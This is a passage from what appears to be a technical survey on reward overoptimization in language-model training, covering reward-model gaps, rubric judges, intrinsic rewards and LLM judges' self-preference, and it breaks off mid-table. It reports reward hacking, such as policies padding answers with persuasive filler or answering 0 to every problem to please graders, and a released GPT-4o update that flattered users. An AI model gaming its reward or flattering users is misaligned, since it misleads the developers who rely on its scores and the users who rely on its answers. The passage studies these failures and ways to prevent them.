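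Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score fell less under heavy optimization. More data generally helped too, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from the optimization, probably because they started with a higher score. But the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for larger and smaller policies, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also almost the same.

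At a given divergence from the starting policy, training with the widely used KL penalty raised the smaller reward model's score but did not measurably improve the gold score. In effect, the penalty stopped training earlier and made the inflation larger. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. They also caution against using KL divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning diverges much further than best-of-n to reach the same gold score.

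Independent normal errors cannot explain the decline, because with such errors a higher score always means a higher expected true reward. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimization produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. They did not test this interpretation separately.

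A rising score does not guarantee even a temporary rise in true reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning with a reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, this surface reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the surface reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The researchers designed the surface reward to be exploitable, so this is an extreme case.

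The gold standard in Gao and colleagues' experiment is itself a learned model, and one of their examples shows why this matters. They gave the policy the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a reward model with 12 million parameters to select the highest-scoring answer from samples of different sizes.

| Number of draws | Selected answer | Smaller model's score | Gold score |
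|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The smaller model scored the tornado above the sponge, and the gold model correctly scored it below. But the gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, even though the sponge is the usual answer to the riddle. The experiment measures how far one learned model departs from another, so the gold score does not show when both overrate the same answer. Human labels can also differ from what people want, as when labelers choose an answer that only looks right, and the researchers acknowledge that their setup leaves this out. For both reasons, the measured gap is probably smaller than the one a real principal would face.

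### A ceiling on the true gain

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the amount of preference data affects these curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit that depends on both the data and the amount of optimization. Their model has a large pool of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The developer has $M$ pairwise comparisons, chosen without advance knowledge of the prompt or the rewards. The trained policy can move at most $K$ nats from a reference policy that takes no account of the rewards. If $\Delta$ is the average true reward of the trained policy minus that of the reference policy, then

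$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof has two parts, one for each quantity in the minimum. The first part uses the fact that a policy close to the reference policy cannot concentrate on very rare outputs. Under the reference policy, true rewards are normal and extremely good answers are rare. A standard inequality from information theory turns this into a limit that holds for every positive number $t$:

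$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The limit is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second part concerns what the developer can learn from the comparisons. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which at most $2pM$ on average are relevant to the prompt. The data contains no information about other answers, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, a policy can pick the best of the roughly $2pM$ relevant answers in the data. The expected maximum of that many normal draws, with the option of zero gain, is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. This bound holds however the developer uses the comparisons, and whether or not the labels are noisy.

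For example, take $K = 10$, $M = 1{,}000$ and $p = 0.01$. The divergence budget alone would allow a gain of up to 4.47σ. But $2pM$ is 20, and $\sqrt{2 \log 21}$ is 2.47, so the true gain is at most about 2.5σ. If the reward-model score rises by 4σ on the same scale as the true reward, at least 1.5σ of that is inflation. In the next table, $K$ and $p$ stay fixed and the amount of data increases.

| Comparisons | log(1 + 2pM) | Ceiling on true gain |
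|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.04 | 2.47σ |
| 10,000 | 5.30 | 3.26σ |
| 100,000 | 7.60 | 3.90σ |
| 1,000,000 | 9.90 | 4.45σ |
| 10,000,000 | 12.21 | 4.47σ |

Increasing the data from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only 80 percent, after which the divergence budget becomes the limit. With 1,000 comparisons, a policy that moves more than about 3 nats from the reference policy may still raise its score, but it cannot raise the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the divergence budget in line with the logarithm of the amount of data.

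The ceiling also applies to the best-of-100 example, which has a divergence of 3.6 nats, so the true gain cannot exceed $\sqrt{2 \times 3.6}$, or about 2.7. The reported gain of 3.55 is above that limit, so a developer could conclude that part of it is inflation without measuring any true rewards. This works only if the score is on the same scale as the true reward. A developer who divided the scores by their own standard deviation, which includes the error, would report 2.51, which is below the limit, and would miss the inflation.

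The true gain can be much lower than the ceiling, or even negative. But Aouad and colleagues prove that a developer can get within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the ceiling by comparing every possible pair within a fixed set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, when $K$ and $M$ are large and $p$ is fixed.

To test the predicted effect of data, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts from real users. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gain in gold score. They repeated the test with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the originals, and with a method that approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a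 KL penalty.

For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, the predicted form, $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gain. A curve based on $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3 percent, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1 percent. Across all ten combinations of model size, label noise and method, the predicted form explained 94.7 to 99.2 percent.

This is good evidence that the benefit of more data diminishes steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve based on $\log M$ without the square root explained 99.0 percent in the first case and did slightly better than the predicted form when the smallest model had noisy labels. The two curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, though the square root fit significantly better with the larger models and noiseless labels. The experiment tests only the shape of the curve,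 since the researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ to the data and did not measure $p$. They also recorded the gain at the number of draws where the gold score peaked, which a developer without a gold score could not find.

The data part of the ceiling also assumes that a comparison provides no information about any answer outside the pair. Real reward models do not meet this assumption. They can learn from one set of answers that, say, working code is better than broken code, and apply this to answers they have never seen. The experiment depends on this ability, since the training comparisons contained no answers to the 128 test prompts. In practice, $p$ has to stand for how well the data generalizes, and there is no established way to measure that. The figure of 2.5σ is therefore a limit within the theory, and a developer could not rely on it without a defensible value for $p$. The other part, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$,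 requires only that the upper tail of true rewards under the reference policy be no heavier than that of a normal distribution. Gold scores on the four prompts the researchers examined were not exactly normal and had a longer tail toward low values.

### Rubric scores

Many developers now replace a reward model's single score with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric makes the standard visible, but a policy can still learn to raise its score from the judge model without improving its answers.

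In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of 1,000 medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge from another developer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers. The stronger judge's grades served as the gold score, but it cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, too much to use at every training step.

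Both scores rose at first, but the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and had fallen by step 600. The training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent, and the gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a second experiment with science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues draw no conclusion from the size of the gap, because one judge may be stricter than the other. Their evidence is that the two scores moved in opposite directions, which a constant difference in strictness cannot cause. A stricter judge whose errors changed as the policy's style changed could still produce this pattern. But the answers had also deteriorated. Late in training they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to the science questions ran to the length limit.

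To stop the policy from relying on shortcuts, the researchers then tried leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step. For example, an answer template that satisfies "well-organized" on every prompt earns less reward if that criterion is often missing. All 16 answers to a prompt were graded on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards were still comparable, and tests always used the full rubric. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600. The training score is the training judge's grade on the training prompts with the full rubric.

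| Criteria dropped | Medical: peak gold | Medical: late gold | Medical: late training score | Science: peak gold | Science: late gold | Science: late training score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 98.0% | 67.5% | 50.4% | 94.8% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 97.8% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 96.3% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 97.6% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 95.7% |

Dropping criteria had little effect on the peak but made the later decline smaller. With half the criteria dropped, the gold score for science still fell by 16.4 points. The training score barely reflected these differences. On the medical task, it ranked the three policies in the reverse of their gold order, though their training scores were within 0.4 points of each other.

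Undeserved credit from the training judge was also less common when half the criteria were dropped in training. The share of all medical criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected was 40.4 percent without dropout and 37.2 percent with it. The improvement was greatest on criteria about content. At step 600, the stronger judge accepted 31.3 percent of context-awareness criteria without dropout and 44.0 percent with it.

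Rubrics often state the same requirement in several ways, so dropping criteria at random may leave a near-copy in place. If three criteria express one requirement and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised the late gold score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points across both subjects and three model sizes. Dropping 60 percent of the criteria individually did worse than dropping none, as did an existing method that gives more weight to the criteria that best separate a policy's answers.

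These gains are modest, and nearly all come from a single training run per setting. In the smallest model, dropping half the medical criteria did not change the late gold score. Both judges also used the same rubrics in the tests, so neither could penalize a fault the rubrics did not mention.

### Two cases from ChatGPT

OpenAI has described two cases in which a reward with an unnoticed bias affected models in public use. In the first, several measures of success agreed but were wrong. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

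The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI initially assessed that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. In *Lecture 9* of a course on training language models, Lambert suggests that reinforcement learning tends to improve whichever reward is easiest to raise.

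OpenAI's standard evaluations before release generally looked good, as did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, reported that these users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. Although the A/B test used real people, it was not an independent measure, because it counted thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. A flattering answer could do well in the test for the same reason that it earned a high reward in training. OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

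Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to continue conversations and praise the user, and set up a channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so no measurement supported the testers' impressions. The company released the update because of the positive results from users. Users complained immediately, and OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision.

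OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The source was a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without the creature words, and found that the reward tended to favor answers with them in 76.2 percent of the datasets it audited. Because each comparison used answers to the same problem, the result could not have come from some prompts getting higher rewards overall. The figure does not show how strongly the reward favored these words.

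The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response nearly 80 times as high as in the rest of ChatGPT. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions, even though the reward applied only to answers with them. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own outputs as training examples helped the habit spread, and it found many examples mentioning goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

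The personality reward favored the fault, and no evaluation score or training metric changed noticeably. One mention of a goblin is harmless, so a grader reading answers one at a time would have had little reason to object. People noticed the goblins because they kept recurring. After users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation, OpenAI looked into its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked the company to include those words in the investigation. Users and staff noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, which led to the audit. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees testing it in Codex, the company's coding tool, saw the goblins at once, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

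## A model's own confidence or verdict as its reward

Reward models need preference data, and automatic checks need a correct answer to every problem. These answers are expensive and become harder to obtain as models approach the level of human experts. Some developers therefore use an *intrinsic reward*, which they compute only from the model's own outputs or probabilities. The model then serves as its own learned objective, so every update to the policy also changes the reward.

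Majority voting rewards agreement. The model writes $N$ solutions to a problem, and each solution earns 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise:

$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\Big[\text{ans}(y) = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{ans}(y_i) = a]\Big]$$

If five of eight solutions end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9, the five that end in 12 earn the reward. Self-certainty instead rewards confident predictions. It measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from the uniform distribution $U$, which treats all tokens as equally likely, and averages this over the $|y|$ tokens of the solution:

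$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

With a vocabulary of two tokens, a 50–50 prediction receives a reward of 0, a 90–10 prediction 0.51 and a 99–1 prediction 1.61. A developer can also show the model its own solution, ask "Is the answer correct?" and use the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. Neither method uses the correct answer to calculate the reward.

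### The sharpening argument

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that intrinsic rewards all *sharpen* a policy, which means that they concentrate its probability on the outputs it already favors. Their argument for majority voting uses the same formula as DPO, in which the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies each output's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. Since the reward is 1 or 0, solutions with the majority answer gain a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ over the rest. If the majority answer had a total probability of $p$, its new probability is

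$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

This is always larger than $p$, so the same answer is even more likely to win the next vote. Repeating the process from each new policy drives $p$ to 1. If every update reached the optimum, the remaining probability, $1-p$, would eventually shrink by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round. A real update moves only part of the way to the optimum. The proof assumes that every update makes some progress and that the majority answer never changes.

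Suppose a model answers a problem with A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. With enough samples, A wins every vote, and the average reward is the probability of A. Let $\beta$ be 1.44, which makes $e^{1/\beta}$ equal to 2, so the odds of A double in each round.

| Round | Average reward | Accuracy if A is right | Accuracy if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
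| 2 | 86% | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 92% | 92% | 8% |
| 5 | 98% | 98% | 2% |

The reward rises in exactly the same way in both cases, so the developer cannot use it to tell them apart.

With few samples, B sometimes wins the vote. It would win a vote of three 35 percent of the time at the start, but the average push still favors A. Ding (2026) calculates in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that with three samples the average push on the log-odds of A is proportional to $p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which is positive when $p$ is above one half, negative when it is below, and zero at one half. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that the push has the same direction for larger odd numbers of samples. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already shown that a majority reward drives the most likely answer's probability to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

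A real dataset contains problems of both kinds. If the model favors the right answer by 60 to 40 on 70 percent of problems and the wrong one by the same margin on the rest, its average accuracy starts at 54 percent. Sharpening its answers to each problem separately raises this to 70 percent, which the developer could have had from the start by taking a majority vote among the model's answers.

He and colleagues checked the argument on four mathematics problems, drawing 1,024 solutions per step. The majority answers started with 7 to 15 percent of the probability, gained more at each of the first ten steps, and had at least 98.5 percent after 50 steps. In another test, they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding low entropy. The model's top answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only three of them.

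### Rise and fall

On larger datasets, He and colleagues found that intrinsic rewards help at first and then do harm. They trained the same small model on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. Training on the majority-vote reward initially matched or beat training on true labels. Later, the reward kept rising while test accuracy fell, a pattern called *collapse*. They also tuned the settings of five intrinsic rewards, and performance eventually declined under nearly every configuration. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

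The five rewards failed in different ways.

| Reward | What it favors | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | The most common final answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Predictions far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability of the whole solution | A high product of token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty per token | Repetitive text |
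| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a solution of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.00003, so shorter solutions get a higher reward. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage, but a model can then raise its average by repeating a phrase it can easily predict.

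Rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts can lead it to give the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a model trained on science questions. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose in one, and derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel in the other. Both times it then gave 0 as its final answer and earned the full reward, because all its other attempts had also ended in 0. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar case, in which a model calculated that 109 + 33 = 142 and then concluded that the value was 0.

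### Why small datasets are safer

The sharpening argument treats each problem separately, so it does not explain why a model would give one answer to all of them. He et al. found that this kind of collapse depends on the number of training problems. They trained for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, and collapse never occurred with 128 or fewer but consistently did with 512 or more. Training directly on a 40-problem test set, without its answers, also improved accuracy on that test and on a second one.

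Training on a small dataset protects the model's general ability but does not make its answers to the training problems correct. Researchers chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all of them and the reward was approaching its maximum, yet accuracy on two separate tests had improved.

He and colleagues suggest that a small dataset changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the policy had moved just 0.057 nats from its starting point, and about twice as far with 512 problems. Ding offers a more specific explanation. In Ding's mathematical model, the log-odds of the answer to problem $i$ are

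$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone and $v$ is a tendency that all problems share, such as a liking for a particular number. With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, so the model takes longer to settle on separate answers. The shared tendency receives a push from every problem, and its growth rate does not fall as $N$ rises. While the problems are still undecided, with the favored answer below about 79 percent, a slight shared tendency keeps growing. A larger dataset gives it more time to take over.

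In Ding's simulations, collapse begins when $\lambda^2 N \ln(F^*/F)$ exceeds about 2.6, where $F$ is the initial push toward the favored answer and $F^*$ is the largest possible push, 0.096. For problems that start at 60 to 40, $F$ is 0.048, so collapse needs about 370 problems if $\lambda$ is 0.1 and about 90 if $\lambda$ is 0.2. Nobody has measured $\lambda$ for a large language model, so the theory does not explain why He and colleagues found the limit between 128 and 512. In a small Transformer, Ding prevented collapse by removing the shared tendency and caused it again by restoring it. Predictions from the network's initial state were right no more often than always predicting collapse.

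He et al. also used collapse to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary training on true labels. Their *Model Collapse Step* is the training step at which reward accuracy, the rate at which the majority reward matches the true reward, falls below 1 percent. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later generally gained more, and the measure predicted the gains better than pass@k did. With settings that speed up collapse, the seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and the whole test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all of them on true labels.

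The researchers say this test needs no true labels. But they define reward accuracy as a comparison with true labels, so a developer without any would have to recognize the collapse some other way.

### Self-grading

A model's verdict on its own work can carry more information than a vote, because the model reads the whole solution before judging it. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. After each solution, the same model received the problem, the solution, the extracted answer and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log-probability the model assigned to "Yes".

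Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to above 90 percent, and stayed close to that of an otherwise identical run trained on true labels. The model probably already knew most of the mathematics it needed. Zhang and colleagues measured the same base model at 26 percent on GSM8K but at 71 percent on MATH500, which has harder problems. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning to present an answer properly.

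When Rentschler and Roberts continued training for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic. Some repeated the final answer many times, and others contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The researchers compare this to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. Accuracy also peaked and then declined when frozen models from two other developers did the grading, so self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own outputs, cannot fully explain the decline.

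The researchers then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators, the model itself and frozen models from three other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy found wording that most of the evaluators accepted. Averaging helps if evaluators make different mistakes, but using the average as the reward trains the policy to exploit the mistakes they share.

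Including the correct answer in the grading prompt for a small fraction of the training problems worked much better. Accuracy remained stable when 10 percent of the prompts contained the answer, and declined only slightly at 1 percent, or about one problem in each update of 96. Rentschler and Roberts think these cases anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. The included answers may also make empty persuasion a poor strategy, since the policy cannot predict when the evaluator will have the answer. The experiment covers one model and one fairly easy dataset, so 1 percent may not be enough elsewhere.

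A model's verdict can also reflect qualities that checking the answer misses. In another test, the researchers gave the model the true answer along with each problem during training, then replaced it with a random answer after training. Models trained on true labels, or on an evaluator's response to "Is the answer correct?", tended to argue for the random answer. A model whose evaluator judged whether the solution led logically from question to answer reached over 80 percent accuracy despite the false hint.

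### Confidence after repeated self-training

Some developers skip rewards and fine-tune a model on its own answers. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) did this for five rounds in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, using Qwen3-1.7B and 3,000 factual questions. Accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions hardly changed, going from 57.3 to 56.7 percent.

The original model was already badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 96.3 percent, so the researchers first rescaled its confidence to match its accuracy. When they applied the same rescaling after five rounds, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Among the fifth of questions on which the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.0 percent. A user who relied on the model only when it seemed sure would have seen more errors, even though overall accuracy on an ordinary test barely changed.

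Self-training does not have to cause this drift. If a model trains once on exact samples from its own distribution, the average update is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The standard procedure departed from this ideal by training on each answer twice, which caused most of the sharpening, and by using a sampling method that discarded unlikely tokens. In a single run without either departure, the entropy of the model's answers stayed flat, whereas it fell 60 percent under the standard procedure. A majority-voting reward, by contrast, pushes the model toward the favored answer even when sampling is exact.

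A developer can correct most of the drift without labels by rescaling the model's confidence after each round until its average uncertainty matches that of the calibrated starting model. This method was nearly as accurate as rescaling with true labels. Training only on the answers the model was most confident about made the drift worse, though Sumit and colleagues tested this only once.

### Exploration and other remedies

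Many attempts to prevent collapse reward variety. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) study how strong such a reward must be. They add a bonus of $-c\log(N_a/G)$ to each solution, where $N_a$ of the $G$ solutions in a group share its answer. Near collapse, a typical group has $G-1$ copies of the leading answer and one other. The leading answer earns 1 for winning the vote and a small bonus, while the other earns only a large bonus. The difference in favor of the rare answer is

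$$c\log G - \left(1 + c\log\frac{G}{G-1}\right) = c\log(G-1) - 1$$

The bonus must therefore satisfy $c > 1/\log(G-1)$, a threshold of 0.514 for groups of eight. Below it, the leading answer keeps gaining. Many training algorithms divide the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, and a bonus added after that step must be about two to three times larger.

Their theory also covers another form of exploration, smoothing the policy toward the uniform distribution. If the smoothing is weak, the policy always ends up favoring one answer, and if it is strong, the policy always stays spread out. At intermediate strengths, the result depends on where the policy started.

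The researchers tested the bonus on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's initial leading answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps without a bonus, the model had collapsed onto one answer for 66 to 79 percent of the problems they counted, compared with at most 2 percent with $c = 0.6$. The same bonus failed when they added it after the division. Preventing collapse raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 samples from 56.1 to 71.0 percent, but it lowered the accuracy of a single sample from 48.1 to 36.5 percent.

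A developer who can select among the samples may prefer the more varied policy. When a separate reward model chose the best of 32 samples, accuracy was 56.9 percent with the bonus and 52.6 percent without it. The untrained model scored higher than both, at 60.3 percent. Hwang and Hwang also prove that, for a single problem, exploration that treats all answers alike never changes their order of likelihood. It can keep the policy producing a correct minority answer but cannot make that answer the most likely one.

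Zhang and colleagues describe two methods that avoid labeling a prompt with the policy's current answers to that same prompt. The first asks the question in two wordings and uses the majority answer to each as the label for the other. The second uses the majority answer of a teacher, which is a slowly updated average of earlier versions of the policy. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 problems.

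| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.2% | 71.2% | 21.1% | 4.6% |
| Majority voting | 64.1% | 73.4% | 40.8% | 9.2% |
| Rephrased questions | 75.9% | 73.8% | 43.8% | 10.6% |
| Slow teacher | 91.9% | 77.8% | 48.5% | 14.3% |
| True labels | 85.1% | 83.6% | 52.9% | 20.6% |

Training with the slow teacher beat training on true labels on GSM8K, but not on the three harder tests. It remained stable, whereas rephrasing prevented collapse on one training set but not on this one. The teacher follows the policy after a delay, so an error they share can still persist. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, makes a similar point about TTRL-Guard, a method that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. With such safeguards, training reinforces errors less, but the reward still depends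 on the model's own answers.

### The case for self-generated rewards

Supporters of self-generated rewards argue that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 takes most people a long time, but the solution 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) is easy to check. Using each model's own verdict as the reward, He and colleagues trained two small models on 4,000 puzzles of this kind. Both reached higher accuracy than with an entropy reward. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, then recovered and settled above 50 percent accuracy, while the true reward kept rising. A version of the smaller model that had already learned to follow instructions improved from just over 60 percent to over 80. The base version succeeded with only one of two wordings of the grading prompt.

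The experiments of Rentschler and Roberts support the same conclusion, since the choice of evaluator affected accuracy less than the choice of model being trained. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model only to check its solutions improved its problem-solving about as much as training it to solve problems. But better problem-solving brought no matching improvement in checking. A model that trains on its own verdicts could therefore improve at solving problems until it can no longer grade its own solutions reliably.

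Checking an answer is also not always easier than generating one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier study that found no advantage for checking on a set of factual questions, and another that found tasks on which models generate answers better than they check them. For majority voting, the advantage is how much more accurate the vote is than a single answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that voting will provide a useful signal as long as this advantage stays positive. Sharpening removes the advantage, because a model that always gives the same answer gains nothing from a vote.

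There is also evidence that wrong votes often do little harm. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out that each update combines many problems, and that a problem's own label accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on it. If the wrong labels push in unrelated directions, they largely cancel. The paper compares updates from majority votes with updates from true labels on five models, using their cosine, which is 1 when two updates point in exactly the same direction. After correction for sampling noise, the cosine was between 0.997 and 1.013, with values above 1 due to estimation error.

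Errors that follow a pattern are much more harmful than random ones. When the researchers reversed 20 percent of the true labels at random, the direction of the update did not change. They then chose which labels to reverse according to the length of the solution. Reversing 20 percent this way lowered the cosine similarity between the resulting update and the true one to 0.287, and at 31 percent the update pointed away from the true one.

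This helps explain why training on majority votes can succeed at first and collapse later. Early errors are mostly specific to one problem, while a habit of answering 0 to everything affects every problem in the same way. It also explains how a model can do better than its own initial votes. Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 steps of majority voting, the majority answer had become correct on 13 of the 66 difficult test problems where it was initially wrong, about three times as many as chance would produce. The model had not trained on any of the 66.

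The training runs were short and used only one model, and true labels still gave better results. On MATH-500, majority rewards raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 74.7 to 77.2 percent, while true labels raised it to 84.5 percent.

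## Language models as judges of their own work

Developers use language models to grade chat answers, translations and research reports because human graders are slow and expensive. A model in this role is called an *LLM judge*, and some of the answers it grades may be its own. Its verdicts on those answers can do more damage as a training reward than as an evaluation, because the policy can learn to exploit them during training but not afterward. When used for evaluation, they can still give the developer a wrong score.

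In absolute grading, the judge scores a single answer, often using a rubric. In pairwise grading, it picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the developer reports how often each model wins. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had each judge reply with only "A" or "B" and recorded the probability of each reply. Judges often favor an answer because of its position, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. If a judge gives its own answer a probability of 0.7 when it appears first and 0.4 when it appears second, the average is 0.55 and that answer wins.

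Neither pairwise nor absolute grading is always better. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites results on RewardBench in which GPT-4o was right 90.5 percent of the time in pairwise grading and 88.0 percent in absolute grading, while smaller models tended to do better with absolute grading. A win rate also depends on the opponent, and an absolute score depends on how strict the judge is.

### Separating self-preference from quality

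A judge that picks its own answers 73 percent of the time may be biased, or its answers may be better. Chen and colleagues treat a judge's score for an answer as the answer's true quality plus a bias. Let $\delta$ be the quality of the judge's own answer minus that of the other answer, and let $b$ be the judge's bias toward its own. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge picks its own answer with probability $\sigma(\delta + b)$. This probability is 73 percent if $\delta$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, and also if $\delta$ is 0 and $b$ is 1, so we cannot tell from the win rate alone whether the judge is biased.

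The researchers therefore subtract the win rate that an unbiased "gold" judge would give the same answers. They call the result the DBG score:

$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

In the example, it is 0 for the better model and 23 percentage points for the biased one. In practice, a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 served as the gold judgment. The table shows some results on 500 prompts from AlpacaEval.

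| Judge | Opponent | Own win rate, by its own verdict | Own win rate, by gold judgment | DBG score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
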